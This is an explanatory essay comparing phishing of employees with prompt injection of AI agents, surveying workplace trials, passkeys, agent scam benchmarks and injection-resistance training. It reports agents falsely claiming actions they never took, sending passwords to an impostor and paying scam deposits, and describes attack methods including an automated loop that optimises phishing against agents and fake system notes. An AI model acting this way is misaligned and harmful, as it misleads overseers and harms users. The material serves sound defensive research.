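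People's clicks are not quite independent, so the real chance of at least one click can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If five of the 50 people click on everything and the other 45 on nothing, the average is still 10%, but a click is certain. In the Washington study, 11% of employees did click on all three emails. The chance can also be lower, because colleagues who sit together may warn each other, or an email may suit everybody's circumstances or nobody's. Suppose half of the emails match something employees are expecting, and each employee has a 20% chance of clicking on those, while nobody clicks on the rest. The average is again 10%, but the chance that an email gets at least one click is only about 50%. The formula is therefore a guide to how quickly small risks add up, not a forecast for a particular office.

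The best argument for training, also in the table, is that the expected number of clicks falls from five to four. If each click means an hour spent cleaning a laptop, training saves a fifth of those hours. But if the first click gives the attacker access to the whole network, avoiding the fifth hardly helps. The harm one click can do depends on the system around the employee.

### Binding a login to the site's address

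A fake login page works because an attacker can use a password typed there to log in to the real site. One-time codes from an app or a text message have the same weakness, although they expire quickly. The victim types the code into the fake site, and the attacker's software enters it on the real site a few seconds later.

Security keys and passkeys remove this weakness. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with a phone held next to it. A passkey is the same kind of credential stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. Its owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

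When a user registers with a site, the user's device creates a new pair of mathematically related keys for that site's address. It keeps the private key and sends the site the public one. The device can use the private key to produce digital signatures, which the site can check with the public key but cannot forge. Logging in then takes four steps.

1. The site sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, which it will accept only once.
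2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is really connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it has one and the user approves, it signs the challenge together with the address.
4. The site checks the signature, the challenge and the address, and lets the user in if all three are correct.

Suppose a user has registered a passkey with PayPal and follows a link to Herley's example of a phishing address, www.paypal.com.evil.com. The page completely convinces the user, and the attacker has obtained a fresh challenge from the real PayPal and passed it on. But the browser gives the device the address it is connected to, and the device has no key for evil.com, so it signs nothing. If a faulty device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and PayPal would reject it. The user also cannot read the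 private key to the attacker over the phone, because the device never displays it.

With phishing-resistant login, users no longer have to inspect the address, a task whose cost Herley estimated at billions of dollars a year. The browser checks it instantly and always distinguishes a digit 1 from a letter l. Like parameterised queries for databases, this protection does not depend on anyone recognising an attack.

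Ho and colleagues recommend hardware authentication of this kind as a likely better use of money than training. They also recommend password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. UC San Diego's own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, uses the broader term two-factor authentication, which includes codes that an attacker can phish. Password managers also offer less protection than passkeys, because a determined user can still copy the password and paste it into the fake site. But the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance *Phishing attacks* notes that they make typing a password unusual, so a request for one is easier to recognise as suspicious.

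### Results at two companies, and what remains open

In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described an attack in 2022 in which at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute, with a link to a copy of the company's login page. Three of them entered their username and password. The fake page then asked for a one-time code, but Cloudflare's employees used security keys and had no codes to enter, so the attackers could not log in.

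Other targets of the same group fared worse. According to Rozema and Davis, its campaigns compromised 9,931 accounts in more than 130 organisations.

Google and Cloudflare were both reporting on themselves, both sell security products, and neither had a control group. Their reports are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be of how much an average company would gain from phishing-resistant login. But Cloudflare's report does show that this kind of login can stop an attack even after employees are deceived, since three of them did what the attackers wanted and the attackers still could not use what they got.

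Security keys do not protect against everything that can follow a click. A link may install malicious software instead of asking for a password. That software may be able to steal the token that a site gives the browser after login to keep the user logged in. In the attack on Cloudflare, anyone who got past the request for a code would have downloaded a program for controlling the computer remotely. The company said its other defences would have stopped the installation.

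Employees also lose their keys and phones, and they need a way back in. If the help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds convincing, an attacker can use Mitnick's old method and phone to ask for one. The 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which cost the company an estimated $100 million according to Rozema and Davis, reportedly began with such a call.

A site may also keep an older login method for users who cannot use their passkey. A fake page can then claim that the passkey is not working and ask for a password and a code instead. As long as the real site accepts them, an account with a passkey can still be phished. To close this gap, the site has to turn the old method off, which makes a good recovery procedure more important.

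Fraudulent payments are the hardest case because the attacker does not need to log in. An employee who has logged in with a security key can still wire money to someone posing as the chief executive. The company in the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues tried to simulate such a fraud, but cancelled the email after it confused staff. The remedy has to be in the payment procedure, and the NCSC advises organisations to confirm all important email requests through a second channel.

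### What is left for employees to do

The National Cyber Security Centre accepts that some phishing will succeed. It advises organisations to keep phishing emails from reaching employees, help employees identify and report any that get through, limit the harm from any that go unnoticed, and respond quickly to incidents. Spotting phishing is part of only one of these four layers of defence, and the centre says organisations often overemphasise it. If employees examined every email in depth, they would have no time left for their work.

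David C's post on bad links recommends filtering email, allowing only approved programs to run, and blocking connections to suspicious sites, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also suggests making Windows open dangerous script files in Notepad, so that an employee who double-clicks on one sees its text instead of running it. This is the same kind of remedy as stopping a computer from automatically running whatever is on a USB stick.

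The centre also tells organisations not to punish people for clicking, for practical as well as moral reasons. People click because they are busy or stressed, for example, and the threat of punishment doesn't make them less so. But it gives them a reason to hide the mistake, and if they do, the security team loses time to contain the attack. The post, as quoted by NetSec.news, advises against "phishing exercises that chastise users for clicking on bad links". By that standard, the warning emails in the Swiss trial, which were copied to the manager, were a bad idea even if they reduced clicking, because the trial measured clicks but not whether frightened employees would report clicking on a real phishing link.

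David C still thinks training is worthwhile. Attackers may target an employee's personal accounts, which company filters do not protect, and use them to get into the company's systems. Employees who recognise a suspicious email can also report it. The security expert Adam Shostack objects on his blog to the assumption that another layer of defence is always good. He asks whether training is the best use of people's time.

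For reporting, the answer may well be yes, because the security team needs only one person to report an email, just as the attacker needs only one person to fall for it. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 9.6% of employees reported the simulated phishing. If each of 50 recipients independently had that chance of reporting an email, the chance of at least one report would be about 99.4%.

Employees can also report phishing quickly. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent a phishing email to 100 people in a company of 1,000, someone would very probably report it within five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study, and automated checks handled enough of the reports that staff had to examine only about 1.5 a day. In the last five months, the reports could have given early warning of 252 real phishing campaigns.

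Reports do not always come in time. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 17 simulated emails drew both clicks and reports, and employees reported only nine of them before anyone clicked. Reporting therefore cannot replace the technical layers, but it is much easier for each employee than having to spot every attack. It can still work when most employees miss an email and some click on it, as long as someone reports it and the security team can act on the report.

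## Where the comparison between people and AI agents holds and where it fails

Several organisations now compare deceived AI agents with deceived employees, but they do not all draw the same lesson.

### Who compares agents with employees

In its March 2026 post on prompt injection, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The worker deals with strangers, some of whom falsely claim that a refund never arrived or make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects that someone will get around them, so ordinary software limits how much the worker can refund.

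Suppose 1,000 people a month make fraudulent refund claims and 2% of them succeed. If the software caps each refund at $50, the company loses at most $1,000 a month. If a successful liar can get $5,000, the company could lose $100,000 a month, even though the worker is fooled just as often.

OpenAI's example of an attack, the email about restructuring materials that worked in 50% of tests, shows why it wants such limits. The user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process, so the agent was supposed to read emails about employee records. Detecting the attack with a filter would require knowing whether last Thursday's meeting took place and whether the compliance system was genuine. OpenAI likens this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It advises developers to ask what controls a human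 in the same job should have, and to build those.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, makes the same comparison and recommends training agents. Palma (2026), in *Your AI Agents Are Eager to Please And Easy to Exploit*, writes that the company has spent 15 years studying how people respond to threats and training them to respond better, and that "Agents deserve the same investment." Palma wants agents to recognise a suspicious instruction the way a trained employee recognises a phishing email.

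KnowBe4 has an obvious commercial interest, since the post ends with an advertisement for its Agent Risk Manager. That product offers threat detection and "active control" of agents, which sounds more like supervision than training. The workplace trials are also an awkward precedent for Palma's recommendation. The employees in San Diego gained so little from training that the investment would be hard to justify unless agents learn better than employees do.

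David C of the National Cyber Security Centre wrote both the post against telling users to avoid bad links and the December 2025 post on prompt injection. In the first, he says of employees that spotting a phish "is not their job". In the second, he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that they cannot fix it in a language model.

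His advice on agents resembles his advice on phishing. He accepts that developers can make a model harder to fool, just as he thinks training employees is still worthwhile. But he wants developers to focus on using software outside the model to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a flaw in how language models are built. Users can be trained, but only OpenAI can fix its model. In the article's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

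This objection is right that OpenAI should act, but it depends on training being effective for people, and the workplace trials give little reason to believe that it is. It also depends on blaming victims for phishing. If designers were largely responsible for phishing too, as the case against blaming users implies, then comparing prompt injection to phishing still leaves OpenAI responsible.

The Decoder's claim that the two kinds of attack work differently is better supported. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could use simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps. A second model played a fraudster who posed as someone trustworthy and gradually asked for more, for example $50 for parking and later a $3,000 deposit for surgery. In a second round, the fraudster also gave the agent direct commands, such as telling it to ignore its safety rules. The table gives the share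 of 160 Chinese-language tasks in which the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked credentials.

| Agent's model | Social engineering only | With direct commands added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety instructions | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |

The commands made GPT-5.4 far more vulnerable but made Opus 4.6 less vulnerable, perhaps because they exposed the fraudster to it. He and colleagues conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are separate abilities. A person who received the same commands in a chat about parking money would probably become suspicious.

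### Are models more gullible than people?

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan (2026) ask why people resist attacks that work on models. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, which they attribute to instinct, social norms, workplace procedures and a reflex to stop when something feels wrong. An unsure worker can ask the boss, whereas a model "will just make the call". Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency that would not fool a child.

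Schneier still opposes blaming users. In *Why Take9 Won’t Improve Cybersecurity*, he criticises a campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds before they click, partly because it "deflects blame from the real causes". The drive-through example fits that view, since one of the worker's defences is a set of procedures designed by the restaurant. People without good procedures can be deceived. Schneier and Raghavan mention a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

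Few studies have tested people and agents on the same deceptions, and two from late 2025 had conflicting results. Both used dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices against their interests. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested 200 people and found that the designs worked on them 31% to 33% of the time, but on agents more than 70% of the time. Larger models and models that reasoned more were more susceptible. *SusBench* (2025) compared 29 people with five agents and found that the two groups avoided dark patterns about equally well. Neither study tested prompt injection, and developers have since released newer models.

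*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares email agents that failed more than 97% of the time with people, who fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing. But the researchers had optimised the agents' standing instructions to make them fail, while the figures for people come from ordinary conditions. The comparison still shows how much a developer's choice of instructions can matter.

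Later evidence contradicts part of what Schneier and Raghavan say about urgency. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, had a model write phishing emails to agents that manage an inbox. The most effective emails presented the request as the next step in work already under way, and GPT-5.4 caught only 25% of these. When the researchers replaced this framing with authority and urgency, both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught all the phishing emails. The percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so each probably represents only about a dozen emails.

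Urgency can still work when it comes with a plausible request. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis built an email agent and sent it four kinds of phishing. In one email, "Dan", supposedly the team lead, asked for login details during a production emergency. The email came from an outside Gmail address, but the agent searched the mailbox and sent him cloud keys and database passwords. Yet the same agent investigated a malicious login request, found that it led to a suspicious site and stopped. Varonis concludes that agents are better than people at spotting technical signs of phishing and worse at judging whether a colleague would ask for something. The evidence for this comparison is limited, because Varonis ran only four scenarios and tested no people.

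Calling current models "far more gullible" than people is therefore too simple. The drive-through attack is an outdated example, since the best models now resist most crude injections. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But some models still do very badly, and a model that catches a fake login page may still send a password to a stranger. Knowing how gullible people are therefore does little to help predict how a particular agent will fail.

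### The four premises applied to agents

The first premise of the case against blaming users, that people often break security rules because of how the mechanism works, applies at least as well to agents. An agent receives its rules and the attacker's text in one sequence of tokens, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other. However, employees who wrote down their passwords were working around rules that made their jobs harder. An agent breaks rules because of its training, its instructions and the text in front of it, not to avoid a missed deadline or an angry boss.

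The second premise was that security competes with people's real work for limited attention and effort. Half of this premise mostly fails for AI agents, because a model does not tire, grow bored or resent the twentieth security rule. The compliance budget therefore has no obvious counterpart, and a model can check its five-hundredth email of the day as carefully as its first. Schneier and Raghavan warn that models go wrong when they have to process a lot of complicated text, but a developer can start each task with a fresh context.

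The claim that security is secondary to the task partly holds for agents. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary errands, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, agents completed the payment or other harmful step in 11% to 35% of the tasks. In 75% of the tasks, they stopped and warned the user. But when the researchers asked the same agents whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites.

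This resembles an employee who would pass a phishing quiz but still click a phishing link on a busy morning, though inattention explains only part of it. In 45% of the cases where the scam worked, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual, on a site stating that the money would not count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents that expressed concern but continued usually cited the user's request as their reason. An employee might reason the same way about an order from a manager.

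A reminder also works much better on agents than on people. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying. Across three models, the warning cut successful scams by 24 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 4%. Phishing training in San Diego reduced clicking by 1.7 points, although the two tests measured different things. A developer can also repeat the warning in every task without the agent learning to ignore it. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, although Schneier and Raghavan say that people are especially careful about such actions.

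Herley's argument about cost, the third premise, is much weaker for AI agents. At his figures, checking web addresses for a minute a day costs each user about $88 a year. A developer can train a model once and give the result to everyone, which comes to $1 per user if the training costs $10 million and the model has 10 million users. OpenAI reports in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it retrained the agent in its Atlas browser and gave the new version to all Atlas users. Users also can't skip a model's training, as they can skip their own by closing the page after ten seconds.

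Herley's inequality still applies, because suspicion has drawbacks even after training ends. If a wary agent refuses a legitimate task, the user has to do it. In the scam website tests, the one-sentence warning also reduced agents' task completion rate on legitimate sites by three percentage points.

Herley's point about who pays for losses also applies to agents, though in a different form. Bank customers had little reason to check addresses because the bank covered their losses. With agents, the developer decides how much to spend on resisting prompt injection, but someone else may lose money if the defence fails. Palma reports that some organisations have frozen their use of agents because nobody would accept liability.

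The fourth premise, that designers and organisations control the conditions, is stronger for AI agents. An employee can complain about a password rule, ask a colleague for help or write the password down. Developers and their customers choose an agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and whether it has anyone to ask.

The part of the original argument about fairness does not clearly apply to AI agents. Blaming an employee for a badly designed system is unfair and can harm the employee's career, but a model has no career, so a developer can call it gullible without doing it an obvious injustice.

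People who work with agents can still be blamed unfairly. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, points out in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that when an employee acts on an AI tool's recommendation, the company's logs usually record only what the employee did. Investigators may then blame the employee for following a recommendation from a manipulated tool.

The practical argument against punishing people was that it leads them to hide their mistakes. Agents can also give a misleading account of what they have done, though not out of fear. In a study by He and colleagues, agents sometimes claimed to have taken an action, such as calling the police, when they had not. Safety instructions cut the fraudster's success rate against GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%, but GLM-5's false claims rose from 187 to 221. GPT-5.4's fell from 64 to 52, so safety instructions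 do not always have this effect. Both models still made false claims, so a security team should check an agent's actions in the logs rather than rely on its report.

### What the attacker keeps and gains

The attacker can still choose the lure, and that choice matters a great deal with agents, as it did in San Diego. On the rebuilt scam websites, agents went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who knows this will ask for a deposit rather than a password.

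The attacker may still need only one success. If OpenAI's example email has an independent 50% chance of working on each agent that reads it, sending it to ten users with similar requests gives a 99.9% chance that it works at least once. Identical copies of a model make it easier for a developer to distribute better training, but they also share weaknesses. Even San Diego's vacation email failed with about seven in ten employees, but an email that reliably fools one copy of a model will probably fool most others with the same instructions and tools.

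Attackers can also rehearse on agents, which they can rarely do on employees. An attacker who practises on a company's staff risks being reported to the security team after the first attempt, but one who knows which model an agent uses can often buy access to that model and practise in private. Tan and colleagues automated this process.

1. One model edits a set of instructions for writing phishing emails.
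2. A second model writes emails from those instructions, and a judge rejects the instructions if the emails look unrealistic.
3. The target agent handles a fresh batch of phishing and genuine emails.
4. A program scores the result, and the new instructions replace the old ones only if the score has improved.

The score is J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁). D is the share of phishing emails that the agent catches, C is the share whose malicious request it complies with, and F₁ is a measure of accuracy that also counts false alarms. A higher J is better for the attacker.

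Before any rehearsal, all six agents caught every phishing email from public collections, several of them about twenty years old. Rehearsed emails scored 0.95 against Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with 0.12 for emails written from the initial instructions. Kimi, Grok and GPT-5.4 also did much worse, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. Rehearsal is a serious threat to some models, and good results against old attacks do not show which ones. Tan and colleagues note that anyone who can run such a loop against commercial models already has the basic capability.

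David C hopes that defenders will notice attackers who are still refining an attack, because their early attempts may cause failed requests to tools. Watching for these failures is good advice when attackers practise on the live system, but it will not catch those who practise on their own copy.

Developers can rehearse attacks too, and they have some advantages. OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent in simulation and gave the attacking model access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The attacking model found an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. An employer testing its staff could not send them thousands of simulated phishing emails a day and see their full reasoning after each one.

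### When training a model is design and when it repeats the mistake

A developer accused of repeating the mistake of blaming users can reasonably reply that the model is part of the system, and that the developer built it, sells it and can change it. Training the model to ignore instructions in a CV is like stopping a computer from automatically running whatever is on a USB stick. Critics of user-blaming told designers to fix their products, so it would be odd to object when developers do so.

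This reply refutes the charge in its general form. Unlike awareness training, model training is the designer's work and takes hardly any of the user's time. It may also be considerably more effective.

The reply is less useful to a company that rents a model and cannot retrain it. Such a company can give the agent instructions, as Varonis did when it told its agent to be wary of phishing and to verify senders' identities, but this is closer to sending staff a memo. With the instructions, the agent refused a fake gift-card offer that it had otherwise tried to redeem, but it sent Dan the passwords with or without them. The company does control what the agent can read and whom it can write to, so most of its responsibility lies there.

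The case against relying on vigilance still applies to a developer when training is the only barrier to prompt injection. A trained model, unlike a parameterised query, has to respond correctly each time. If nothing else limits what the model can do, the developer is relying on its vigilance, just as a company relies on a clerk's when one click can open the whole network. The model may be much more vigilant than the clerk, but it may also read far more messages from strangers, including some that the attacker has tested on an identical copy.

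The criticism also applies when people blame a failure on the model and leave its permissions unchanged. The model usually was fooled, just as the clerk did click, but people who treat that as the whole explanation work only on making the next attack less likely to succeed, not on reducing the damage if it does. OpenAI at least partly avoided this mistake after the resignation email by strengthening the safeguards around its agent as well as retraining the model.

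Varonis likewise recommends restricting the agent as well as improving its instructions. The agent would need approval to write to new addresses, and it could search less company data when an outside email had prompted the task. The approval rule would have prevented the agent from sending Dan the passwords on its own, even if it still believed him. Only telling the agent more firmly to check who Dan was, while leaving the passwords in a mailbox from which it could write to anyone, would be like responding to a clerk's mistake with only more training.

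## Training agents to resist injected instructions

Developers can make a model harder to fool in two ways. Injection-resistance training changes the model's weights so that it ignores or refuses instructions found in untrusted content. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and use the agent's standing instructions to tell the model to be suspicious, as Varonis did with its email agent. Some early training methods seemed to work but failed once attackers adapted to them.

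### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the highest priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, and the lowest to text returned by tools, such as web pages.

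Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and disregard those that conflict, because a model that ignored everything below the top rank would ignore its users and be useless. For example, if a developer has set up a car sales assistant, the model should speak Spanish when a customer asks it to, but disregard a customer's instruction to sell a car for $1.

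The researchers made different training examples for instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and instructions that conflict with them. For the first kind, a model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and the researchers placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the poem it would have written if the developer had made the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

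"The Instruction Hierarchy" uses a simpler rule for web pages, treating every instruction on them as conflicting with higher-priority instructions. A second model was rewarded for planting instructions in search results that confused the main model, which was then trained to answer as if the planted text were absent.

The trained model was 63% better, by the paper's measure, at resisting attempts to extract the developer's hidden instructions. It was also more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, although its training included none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which calls this work the first training-based response to the problem, extends the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

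A ranking helps only if the model uses the labels that show where each passage came from. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can override its label.

### Training on pairs of answers

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained models on pairs of answers built from a public collection of exercises. In each pair, one answer ignores an injected instruction and the other obeys it.

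1. Take an exercise that has an instruction and some data. In their example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describes the function's task, which is to determine whether a number is prime.
2. Pick another exercise at random, such as "Do dinosaurs exist?", and add it to the end of the data.
3. Record the Python function as the good answer and "No, dinosaurs are extinct" as the bad one.
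4. Adjust the weights so that, given the combined text, the model becomes more likely to write the good answer and less likely to write the bad one.

Nobody has to invent attacks or judge answers, because the collection already contains both answers.

An earlier method, StruQ, trained models only on the good answer. But a model can write an astronomical number of different answers, so making one of them more likely may hardly affect the probability of the bad one. SecAlign pushes the bad answer down directly. Let x be the text with the injection, p the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave to it. Training minimises

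loss = −log σ(βM), where M = log [p(good | x) / p₀(good | x)] − log [p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x)].

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. Before training, p equals p₀, so M is zero. As the good answer becomes more likely than it was in the original model, and the bad one less likely, M rises and the loss falls. The comparison with p₀ keeps the model from drifting far from the original and losing its other abilities.

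Chen and colleagues then attacked a small Llama 3 model with software that used the model's weights to search for effective injections. The strongest of these attacks succeeded on 97% of 208 texts against the original model, 45% after StruQ training and 8% after SecAlign training.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) revised SecAlign because it had made models much less useful as agents. They tested a larger Llama model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks for agents with injected ones. A fixed set of attacks succeeded on 14.7% of the pairs before training and 1.9% afterwards.

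### Attackers who adapt

Soon afterwards, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke Meta-SecAlign. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The attacker repeatedly proposed several versions of an attack, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta-SecAlign's attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96%.

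Human attackers did even better than software. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. In a subset of scenarios where the two could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That is their answer to the objection that these attackers had more computing power, and sometimes more information, than most criminals. They also argue that a defence should not count as secure if it can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware. The effort required still matters when estimating everyday risk, but less so when attackers can practise on a rented copy of the model.

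Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against fixed or weak attacks, which teaches a model to resist those attacks and little else. Researchers in image recognition had learned the same thing years earlier. They achieved real resistance with adversarial training, which searches for new attacks on the model as it learns.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, made this affordable for prompt injection. Their training works as follows.

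1. Start with a simple injection of the kind SecAlign uses.
2. Have an attacker model propose eight new versions of it.
3. Let the model in training answer each version, and have a judge model score from 1 to 10 how far each answer carries out the injected instruction.
4. Keep the version with the highest score, give the attacker the judge's comments, and repeat until there have been 30 rounds, or 240 attempts.
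5. Train the model to prefer the good answer despite the best injection found, then attack the updated model with the next examples.

In one example, the user asked for a program that finds prime numbers. The search produced a fake system note that listed displaying an anagram of the word "fire" as a required validation step once the code was finished. This presents the injection as the last step of the user's task, so it no longer competes with that task.

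SecPO also changes the loss used in SecAlign. SecAlign compares the model with how the original model behaved on text containing the injection. Because the original model often obeyed the injection, this comparison keeps the trained model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove. SecPO instead compares the model with how the original behaved on the same text without the injection.

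Suppose the original model gives the good answer a probability of 0.2 and the bad one 0.6 when the text contains an injection, and 0.6 and 0.001 when it doesn't. (Real answers are long, so their probabilities are far smaller.) Before training, M is 0 under SecAlign and log(0.2/0.6) − log(0.6/0.001), or about −7.5, under SecPO. The lower value raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.14 and makes the first adjustment about a third larger. If an injection does not affect the original model's answers, M starts at 0 under both methods. SecPO therefore concentrates on the examples where the injection most shifts the original model toward the bad answer.

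Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way in 18 hours on 16 specialised chips. They reused the attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Then they attacked it with the search method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which they had not used in training, allowing up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks: share of cases that succeeded | Adaptive attacks: share of cases with a success in 800 attempts |
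|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign did nearly as well as SecPO against the fixed attacks, but it was hardly better than no training against the adaptive attacker. The 8.8% is 7 of the 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. Even so, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

SecPO is weaker against injections that are close in meaning to the user's task. On another benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded in 12.3% of such cases, compared with 7.6% of all cases. In one of them, the user wanted a medical diagnosis and the injection asked for a plausible but wrong one, though the trained model resisted it. SecPO also assumes that ordinary software has already labelled each passage as trusted or untrusted, so it offers no protection when the model has to work that out for itself.

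### Telling the agent to be suspicious

Injection-resistance training teaches a model whose instructions to follow, while a warning requires it to judge whether a message is deceptive, even when the message contains no instructions for the model.

Warnings can be very effective, as the one-sentence warning about scam websites was, but they may stop working when the attack changes. In the tests by He and colleagues, safety instructions almost always protected GPT-5.4 from the fraudster, but they failed in nearly half of the tasks when the fraudster also used direct commands.

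The effect also depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* reports 220,000 tests of 11 models with 10 sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

Some of the best instructions told the model to check whether the sender's address and the links in the email used the same domain. The best result was a detection rate of 93.7% for phishing emails. But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the address and the links, and against such emails the detection rate fell by up to half. The models had followed their instructions. Of their long explanations for letting one of these emails through, 98% were consistent with treating the matching domains as a sign of safety. Phishers had defeated the advice to check web addresses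 in much the same way, by registering names that passed each new check. Narrow instructions also made some capable models up to 19 percentage points worse at catching phishing, because the models stopped considering other signs.

Nasr and colleagues found a similar weakness in defences that use the prompt to make the user's task more prominent. One marks the text the model should pay attention to, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% against both defences.

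Some deceptive emails give the model no reason to apply a ranking of sources. Tan and colleagues' AgentPhishing benchmark excludes explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions. In one of its emails, a supposed colleague chats about a database migration, then asks for an access token before the work begins on Monday. Reading and answering such requests is an email assistant's job. In one evaluation of nine agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. Tan and colleagues also mention SCAM, a benchmark from the password-manager company 1Password that tests the same weakness by including phishing in agents' ordinary work.

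Developers can also train models to be suspicious. He et al. had an attacker model invent scams and keep notes on which ones worked. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to resist these scams. It earned rewards for checking claims, for example by calling a relative who supposedly needed money, and lost them for making transfers or opening credentials.

The training reduced the fraudster's success rate from 84.3% to 38.8% of tasks. An automated search for the best safety instructions, without changing the model's weights, reduced it only to 73.8%. The number of times the model falsely claimed to have taken an action also fell, from 120 to 37. The small model may have been unable to follow the instructions, whereas GPT-5.4 only needed to be given them. A company that relies on warnings should therefore test them on the exact model it uses.

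### Recent commercial models

Commercial models have improved quickly. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and in June 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Claude Fable 5's system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the percentages are presumably shares of attempts.

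*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card, describes further improvement against indirect injection. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it cannot verify. An attacker can exploit that weakness without any obvious injection, as in the email that claimed an assistant "has full authorization".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, the testers ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Some runs used Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions, and others had no added safeguards.

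| Model | Safeguards | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
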